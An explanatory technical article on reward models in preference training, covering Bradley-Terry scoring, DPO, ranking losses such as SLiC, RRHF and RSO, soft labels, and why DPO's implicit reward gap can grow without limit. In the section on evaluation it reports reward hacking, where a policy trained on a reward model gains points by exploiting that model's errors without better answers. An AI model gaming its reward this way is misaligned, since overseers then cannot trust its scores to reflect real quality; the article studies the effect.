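# Reward models as rankings or as targets: what preference-based training loses when it discards the size of the reward

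## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train language models to give answers that people prefer. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

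Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of the same forum post, giving summary A 2.0 and summary B 1.8. Someone training a language model on these scores can either record only that A wins, which treats the pair exactly as if B had scored −5, or record that A is better by 0.2 and train the language model to favour A by a correspondingly small amount. The choice matters only if the 0.2 means something, and its meaning depends on how the reward model came to produce it.

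### The training pipeline

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any passage but not to answer questions reliably. They then train it on example answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Later training starts from this fine-tuned model. Developers also measure how far later training has moved the model from this starting point, and for that purpose they call the fine-tuned model the *reference policy*. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the system being trained, here a language model treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

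Next, labellers compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The developers fit a reward model to the judgements. Finally, they generate answers to new prompts with the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm for this last step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes a lot of compute because it generates new answers throughout training.

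For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Preference training is now one part of a longer sequence. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says that preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

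### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Labellers supply only choices, so the developers need an assumption that links choices to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

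$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*. A gap of zero gives even odds. For summaries A and B the gap of 0.2 gives a probability of about 55% that a person picks A. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. No finite gap gives certainty, a point that Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, treat as a source of trouble for methods that train on a limited number of comparisons.

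To fit the scores, developers choose the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. Write $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. No labeller ever writes down 0.2. The number comes out of the fit: if people chose A in 55 of every 100 comparisons like this one, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.2, since the logarithm of 55/45 is 0.2. In real datasets most pairs carry a single judgement, so the network has to estimate those odds by generalising from similar pairs. The gap is therefore an estimate of how reliably people would pick A, which need not be the same as how much better they think A is.

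With more than two answers, the Plackett-Luce model does the same job for a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If $\tau(k)$ denotes the answer in place $k$, the probability of the full ranking is

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(j)})}}.$$

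Each factor is a *softmax*, the standard way of turning a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. If we add a summary C with a score of 0.5 to the example, A has a 49% chance of coming top, B has a 79% chance of beating C for second place, and the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 38%. With $K=2$ the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Developers who collect rankings do not always use the full-ranking formula. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs (36 pairs for nine answers) and used the pairwise loss.

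### Why only gaps carry meaning

Suppose we add a constant $f(x)$, which can differ between prompts, to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the numerator and denominator both gain the factor $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels. The same happens in every factor of the Plackett-Luce product. Scores of 2.0 and 1.8 therefore give the same predictions as scores of 102.0 and 101.8, and we couldn't distinguish the two pairs with any amount of comparison data.

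Developers therefore set the zero point by hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shifted its reward model's outputs so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset but does not determine the constant for each prompt. A score of 2.0 on one post and 1.0 on another does not show that the first summary is better, because the training loss never compared summaries of different posts.

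The scale of the scores is a convention too, though of a different kind. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, write the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature $\gamma$, a positive number that divides the gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\gamma}\right).$$

The formulas above implicitly set the temperature $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the gap of 0.2 between A and B would imply that 88% of people pick A, not 55%. Once the temperature is fixed, the data determine the size of the gaps, but not the zero point. Interpreting the size of a reward model's gaps therefore requires knowing the temperature used in its training, while using only the order of the scores does not.

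Reward gaps can also be expressed in Elo points, the rating unit of competitive chess. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts them at about 174 points per unit of reward. The 0.2 gap between A and B is therefore about 35 points, which would be a small advantage in a chess match.

### The best policy for a given reward

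A policy that simply maximised the reward would put all its probability on whichever answer scored highest, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

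averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of separation. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model learned. Without enough of it, a policy can go on raising its score while the quality of its answers falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

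This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Put the penalty inside the average and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

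This is almost a KL divergence. The expression in the last denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is $\pi^*$. The normaliser $Z(x)$, called the *partition function*, sums over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model.

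The optimal policy in this solution depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write A and B, and $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. With a gap of 0.2, the optimal policy writes A about 1.5 times as often as B, since $e^{0.2/0.5} \approx 1.5$. With a gap of 2.0, it writes A about 55 times as often. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt again has no effect, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it, but doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

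### The implicit reward and DPO

The solution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So any policy can be read as the optimal response to some reward, called its *implicit reward*, which is the scaled log-ratio on the right plus a constant for each prompt. An answer's log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability, every reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

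The partition function looks like an obstacle, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Subtract the implicit rewards of two answers and it disappears:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts it into the loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of an answer $y$ under that policy. The DPO loss is then

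$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The language model also does not have to generate new answers during training, and this simplicity explains much of the method's popularity.

DPO in its original form learns from human choices, but a variant called DPO-sft uses a reward model. The developers sample pairs of answers from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and label the higher-scoring answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. In the example, A becomes $y_w$ and B becomes $y_l$, and the 0.2 gap between their scores does not enter the loss. A loss that depends on the reward model only through the order of its scores is a *ranking loss*. The policy's implicit reward also gives a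 gap for every pair, so one can instead train the policy until its gap equals the reward model's, which is 0.2 here. Fisch and colleagues do this with a squared error between the two gaps, which is one example of a *reward-matching loss*.

### Two standard test tasks

Much of the evidence on these losses comes from two public datasets. The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset consists of Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters added. Stiennon and colleagues cut about 3 million posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so that length would have less influence on judgements of quality. In a typical post, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach, and a good summary has to mention the date, the beach and what he wants to know. They then collected 64,832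 comparisons, each between two summaries. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a checked sample, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) comes from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, the workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so training treats the rejected reply as the better one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added mostly helpfulness data. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The team dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated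 the rest equally.

HH is the noisier of the two. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The two halves of the data also conflict, so a reward model trained mainly on one half does much worse than chance on the other. HH comes with no standard fine-tuned model to serve as the reference policy, so research groups make their own, which is one reason to be careful when comparing HH results across papers.

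### Two ways to score the result

The usual measure of success on both tasks is the *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beats a fixed comparison answer. The comparison is normally the poster's own summary on TL;DR and the reply the crowdworker preferred on HH. A win rate is itself ordinal, meaning that it records which answer is better but not by how much. An answer that narrowly beats the poster's summary counts as much as one that beats it easily, so a training method that mainly made good answers much better would raise the win rate only slightly.

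Either the reward model that guided the training or an independent judge can decide which of two answers wins. Using the reward model shows how well the training method raised the score it was meant to raise. The independent judge can be a panel of people or, at lower cost, a strong language model instructed to compare the two answers. Pandey and colleagues report results from both kinds of judge for DPO, which they trained on the human comparisons, and for DPO-sft, which they trained on 16 pairs of fresh samples per prompt, labeled using their reward model. Their independent judge was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model.

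| Task and judge | DPO | DPO-sft |
|---|---|---|
| HH, reward model | 54.6% | 87.4% |
| HH, independent judge | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| TL;DR, reward model | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| TL;DR, independent judge | 60.3% | 60.6% |

On HH, the reward model puts DPO-sft almost 33 points ahead of DPO, and the independent judge finds no difference between them. This is partly because DPO-sft had learned from that reward model and DPO had not. But if the higher scores had reflected better answers, the independent judge should also have favoured DPO-sft at least slightly. Pandey and colleagues read this as a sign of reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors to gain points without improving. One such error is the bias towards longer summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation reward model. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the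 reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76% of the time.

Independent judges have biases too. In most such comparisons, including those in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a later study of DPO, researchers shuffle the order of the two answers because a language model's verdict can depend on which it reads first. The verdict can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, human raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them only 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary better covered the important information, which would have reversed the result. It tended to pick longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the prompt also asked about concision, the figure rose to 54%, and GPT-4 agreed with individual raters about as often (67%) as the raters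 agreed with one another (65%). A difference of two or three points between training methods, measured by a single judge, is therefore weak evidence that one produces better answers.

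## What does a ranking loss keep, and what does it discard?

DPO-sft uses a reward model to choose the preferred answer in each pair, but ignores how far apart the two scores are. SLiC and RRHF, two other alternatives to PPO, do the same. The three methods differ in the shape of the loss and in how many answers they compare at once, but all of them could be trained just as well on a sorted list of answers as on the scores.

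### SLiC, RRHF and DPO-sft

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) began as a way to improve text generators without human feedback. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, had a fine-tuned model write several candidate texts, scored each one by its similarity to a human-written text, and trained the model to make the more similar candidates more likely. A year later Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

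$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{sft}} \mid x).$$

The first term is a *hinge*, which is positive until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the margin $\delta$, and zero after that. The experiments use $\delta = 1$, so a pair stops contributing to this term once the winner is about 2.7 times as likely as the loser. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model close to its starting point by rewarding it for giving high probability to $y_{\text{sft}}$, an example answer from the fine-tuning data. The margin is the same for every pair, so the reward model is used only to choose which answer is $y_w$.

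SLiC does not need a score for each answer. Zhao, Joshi and their co-authors tried one labelling model that scored each summary separately and another that read two summaries and picked the better one. They ran the pairwise model as a knockout tournament, in which eight candidates yield seven labelled pairs. It agreed with held-out human choices slightly more often than the scoring model did (73.2% against 71.3%). The policy trained with the pairwise model won 66% of human comparisons against the PPO-trained summariser of Stiennon and colleagues, and the policy trained with the scoring model won 56%. A pairwise labeller may therefore be the better choice for a method that uses only the order of the answers.

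RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) extends the idea to several answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect $k$ answers to a prompt, which may come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and obtain a score $r_i$ for each. They then compute $p_i$, the policy's log-probability for answer $i$ divided by the answer's length, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)\ -\ \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

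The sum runs over all pairs in which answer $j$ scored higher than answer $i$. The loss has no margin, so a pair adds to it only while the policy ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the top-scoring answer. The loss uses the scores $r_i$ only to determine which pairs enter the sum and which answer is $y_{\text{best}}$.

Yuan and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that comparisons are easier to learn from than absolute rewards and that using them avoids the extra network PPO needs to estimate a baseline. Their results show no obvious disadvantage. Starting from the same model, RRHF and PPO reached the same average reward on HH (−1.03), and human judges gave RRHF 27 wins, 25 losses and 48 ties. PPO does use the size of the score, but any advantage from this might not have shown, because PPO is hard to tune and the human test was small.

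Unlike SLiC and RRHF, DPO-sft measures each answer's probability relative to the reference policy and has no margin at which its loss stops falling. Raising the preferred answer's relative probability further above the other's always lowers the loss, however small the difference in their rewards.

### RSO: scores choose the samples, order labels them

Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) makes partial use of the scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that DPO estimates the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and that the natural data for this purpose would be pairs of answers drawn from $\pi^*$ itself. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but one can sample from the reference policy and throw some of the answers away. Their procedure has four steps:

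1. Draw 64 candidate answers to a prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Accept each candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted.
3. Repeat until eight candidates have been accepted, and group them into pairs.
4. Label the better answer in each pair with the reward model, and train with the DPO loss or a hinge loss.

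With enough candidates, the accepted answers follow the distribution $\pi^*$ as the reward model defines it. The size of the reward gap matters in step 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, a candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance, and a candidate three points below has a chance of about 0.2%. By step 4, the size of the gap no longer matters.

RSO and DPO-sft use the same loss and labelling rule. They differ only in whether scores influence which answers enter the training set, so comparing them isolates that effect. Liu and colleagues also trained plain DPO on the human-labelled pairs. The automatic judge below, a large language model, compared each policy's answers with the reference answers in the dataset. The human raters saw one answer from each of the three policies and picked the best, with some ties.

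| Training data | TL;DR, automatic judge | TL;DR, human choice | HH, automatic judge | HH, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs (DPO) | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Reference-policy samples (DPO-sft) | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Accepted samples (RSO) | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO beats DPO-sft in every column. Some of that gain could come from order alone, since keeping the best eight of 64 candidates would also improve the data. Setting $\beta = 0$ keeps only those top eight, and Liu and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.5$ gave a higher win rate than 0, 0.05 or 5. They measured win rate with the same reward model used in training, so the result shows that using the size of the gaps helped raise the reward, but not necessarily that it improved the summaries.

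### Four summaries, two sets of scores

Suppose a reward model scores four summaries of one post, in two cases that rank them in the same order. The weights in the table are the softmax of the four scores in each case. If the reference policy is equally likely to write each summary and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would write them in these proportions.

| Summary | Score, first case | Weight | Score, second case | Weight |
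|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.07 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.02 | −1.0 | 0.04 |

In the first case, there are two good summaries and two poor ones, and the optimal policy produces A and B almost equally often. In the second, A is much better than the other three. SLiC, RRHF and DPO-sft receive the same training data in both cases, the ranking A over B over C over D. RSO would sample differently. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would have a 67% chance of accepting B alongside A in the first case and a 2% chance in the second. But once RSO has paired A with B, it gives the pair the same label in both cases.

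A ranking loss keeps only the order of the scores. This is useful when a reward model's scale is wrong, because a model whose gaps are all ten times too large gives the same ranking as a well-calibrated one. Pandey and colleagues nevertheless criticize SLiC and RRHF for keeping only ranking information. The two methods discard three kinds of information.

*Gaps within a pair.* A leads B by 0.2 in one case and by 2.0 in the other, but the label is the same.

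Ranking more answers adds comparisons but doesn't recover the size of the gaps between them. A full ranking of A, B, C and D is the same whether B's reward is close to A's, as in the first case, or close to those of C and D, as in the second. The 2022 SLiC paper tested a list-wise loss whose margin grows with the number of places between two candidates. That loss sets the same margin between A and B as between B and C, although in the first case the reward gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B. When many answers are ranked, an answer's rank shows roughly what share of the policy's output it beats, but not by how much.

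A ranking loss discards the relative importance of prompts. Reward gaps, unlike scores, are comparable across prompts, since a gap of 3 always means the same odds that the better response is preferred. Suppose the two summaries of one post differ by 0.2, those of another differ by 3, and a policy writes each summary half the time. Switching entirely to the better summary raises the expected reward by 0.1 on the first post and by 1.5 on the second, but at the start of training, the DPO loss and the weight on its gradient are the same for both. This equal weighting would matter less if the policy had unlimited capacity and training time, because it could fit both posts. A real policy shares its parameters across prompts, so improving on one can make it worse on another.

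The information lost by discarding the size of the reward is clearest when the scores are exact. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on problems such as choosing which customers a route should visit, where a program can compute the exact value of every solution. Standard preference training gives the same signal for two routes whose values differ by 0.01 as for two that differ by 10, the paper points out, while the classic policy-gradient update grows with the difference. Language data has no exact values, but the estimated reward gaps between answers also vary. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public preference datasets, plots the gap between chosen and rejected answers under two reward models. The two distributions have similar shapes, and both models score some rejected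 answers above the chosen ones.

Adding the gap to a ranking loss does not always help. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues tried a version of SLiC whose margin was proportional to the difference between the two candidates' scores. On four summarisation datasets, it improved overlap with human-written summaries by 3.63% over the fine-tuned model, while the constant margin improved it by 4.27% and the list-wise loss by 3.49%. However, their scores measured similarity to a single human-written text, and a given difference in similarity need not correspond to a given strength of preference. The result is a reason not to assume that the size of any score is worth matching, but it is weaker evidence about the gaps of a Bradley-Terry reward model.

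### Hard, sampled and soft labels

DPO can learn the strength of a preference from a large set of human labels, even though no single label records it, because people disagree more often when the preference is weak. If human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a reward lead of 0.2 wins 55% of its comparisons, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95%.

To see how DPO recovers it, let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A over B, and let $\Delta$ be the policy's implicit reward gap between them. The average DPO loss on this pair is

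$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

As when fitting a reward model, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 3 when 95% of the labels favour A. The labels for B reduce the gap, so the ratio of A labels to B labels determines its size. Although DPO on such data has the form of a ranking loss, with enough labels it trains the policy towards the true gap.

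Always labelling the higher-scoring response as the winner removes the disagreement among human judges. A then wins 100% of the time whether it leads by 0.2 or by 3, even though the reward model estimated from thousands of human judgements that a response leading by 0.2 wins only 55% of the time. A developer can avoid this by drawing the label at random, so that A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, or by using that probability as $p$ in the formula above.

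| Type of label | A leads by 0.2 | A leads by 3 | Implicit gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A always wins | A always wins | No finite value |
| Sampled | A wins 55% of draws | A wins 95% of draws | Near the reward gap, given many draws |
| Soft | 0.55 | 0.95 | Equal to the reward gap |

Sampled labels preserve the size of the gap through how often they favor the lower-scoring answer, even though those labels look like errors next to hard ones. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, 45% of the labels favor the lower-scoring answer. Averaging out the sampling noise takes many draws. After 100 draws on this pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2, as large as the gap itself. Soft labels give the loss the same minimum without this noise.

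*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a binary label as one draw from the Bradley-Terry distribution and a soft label as an estimate of the underlying probability. The estimate can come from a vote among several raters or from a reward model's scores. Applying a 50% threshold turns a soft label into a binary one, but the soft label can't be recovered from a single binary label.

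Pandey and colleagues compared hard and soft labels directly on HH. They replaced the hard labels in DPO-sft with the softmax of the two scores, which for a pair equals $\sigma$ of the gap. The win rate under their independent judge rose from about 67% to 69%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the gain is small and not quite certain.

Most pairs in human preference data have only one label, so a policy large enough to memorise each pair separately is trained on no conflicting labels. In that case, human labels have the same effect as hard labels.

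### Why DPO's implicit gap can grow without limit

Fisch and colleagues analyse the case where labels don't disagree. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. They show in Proposition 1 that every policy that minimises the DPO loss then has an infinite implicit reward gap between the winner and loser of every pair, for any $\beta > 0$.

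The pairs share no answers and each answer has its own parameter, so the policy can adjust each pair's gap $\Delta_i$ without affecting the others. The loss on a pair, $-\log \sigma(\Delta_i)$, falls towards zero as $\Delta_i$ grows but never reaches it at any finite gap. The total loss therefore approaches zero only as every gap goes to infinity. This argument does not depend on how strong each preference is. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) applies it to pairs on which people would split about evenly, and finds that DPO does not distinguish them from clear-cut ones.

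The gap depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it becomes infinite whenever the loser's probability goes to zero and the winner's does not, even if the policy is unlikely to write the winner. Corollary 1 assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, a policy minimises the loss if and only if it gives no probability to any losing answer and some probability, however small, to every winning one. The remaining probability can all go to texts that nobody has compared.

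The DPO loss does little to constrain the winner's probability. Suppose A is preferred to B, the reference policy is equally likely to write either, and $\beta = 0.5$. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has a loss of about 0.60 on this pair, and its implicit gap is 0.2, which matches the reward model's scores. Another policy writes A once in a million attempts, B once in $10^{30}$, and an unrelated text the rest of the time. This second policy is useless, yet its loss is about $10^{-12}$, far lower than the first policy's.

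The loser's probability is easier to lower than the winner's is to raise. A winner with a probability of 0.3 cannot become ten times as likely, but a loser can always become ten times less likely, and either change would widen the gap by the same amount. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the shape of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the losing answer, and that pushing its probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the winner.

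In the original objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but in the DPO loss it only multiplies the log-ratios. When the target gap is finite, a larger $\beta$ still keeps the policy closer to the reference, because matching a reward gap of 0.2 requires a difference in log-ratios of $0.2/\beta$. When the target gap is infinite, the required difference is infinite for any $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ does make the loss flatten out sooner. The policy reaches an implicit gap of 5 when the log-ratios differ by 10 at $\beta = 0.5$, but only when they differ by 100 at $\beta = 0.05$. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where it lies.

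The assumptions are strong, but Fisch and colleagues argue that they are more realistic than they look, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. Overlapping pairs would keep the gaps finite if people's labels conflicted, but a reward model's hard labels never conflict because they all follow one ordering. Multiplying the scores by a larger constant always fits every label better, so the gaps still go to infinity even when the pairs overlap. If a developer trained on all six pairs from the first case above, the limiting policy would never write B, although B's score implies that 45% of people prefer it to A.

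Assuming a separate parameter for each answer is less realistic, since a language model uses the same weights for every text. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the opposite extreme, a policy with too few parameters to fit every reward. In an example with three answers and one parameter, DPO can reverse a preference and lower the expected reward, and the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Limited capacity can therefore stop the gaps from growing without limit, but it introduces a different distortion.

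Fisch and colleagues analyse a toy model that picks each word independently. Suppose the winning summary is "tips for a beach date" and the losing one is "tips for a lake date". They differ only in "beach" and "lake", so each training step makes "beach" more likely and "lake" less likely. Probability moves from the winning summary towards "beach beach beach beach beach", and an upper bound on the winning summary's probability falls at every step. The problem is worse when the two answers are similar. Stopping training early would limit it on similar pairs, but would leave pairs that differ more underfitted.

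Real training runs stop long before any gap becomes infinite, but they can move in that direction. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracked a small language model, Pythia-410M, during DPO training on HH. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers could fall while the gap between them grew, and probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in.

It is less clear how much this harms the finished policy. A hinge loss on the same log-ratios stops widening the gap at a fixed margin, so it should produce better policies if runaway gaps do serious damage in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues compared it with the DPO loss on RSO samples. The automatic judge slightly favoured the DPO loss on both tasks, and human raters showed no consistent preference. But Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best win rate from each run, which would tend to discard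 a policy that had started to degenerate. Also, for most pairs, a fixed margin is no closer to the reward model's gap than an infinite one. Soft labels do give each pair its own finite target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) relies on this, since a finite optimal reward exists whenever every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Matching the reward gap directly, as in Fisch and colleagues' squared-error loss, also gives each pair a finite target.

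## Is a ranking enough to find the best policy?

A reward-matching loss can give a pair a finite target only if the intended size of the reward gap is specified. Whether a developer needs this information depends on what counts as the best policy. If the aim is the highest average reward over all prompts, comparisons alone may not be enough to identify the best policy. If the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible, a simple method that uses only the order of the scores is close to optimal.

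### Two developers with the same rankings

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons between answers can always pick the best available policy. They start from a developer's preferences over whole policies. If these preferences satisfy some standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, the developer ranks policies by their total expected reward,

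$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

for some reward function $r$. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt. Rankings of answers are much less restrictive, because they stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, and the transformation can differ from prompt to prompt.

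The proof needs only two prompts:

1. Suppose the available policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, which differ only on prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$. Policy $\pi_1$ gives the better answer to $x_1$, and $\pi_2$ gives the better answer to $x_2$.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about $x_1$ and prefers $\pi_1$, while the other cares more about $x_2$ and prefers $\pi_2$.
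3. The two developers would label every pair of answers identically, so their datasets are the same.
4. An algorithm that sees only the dataset returns the same policy for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong policy.

More comparisons would not help, since the developers would agree on those too.

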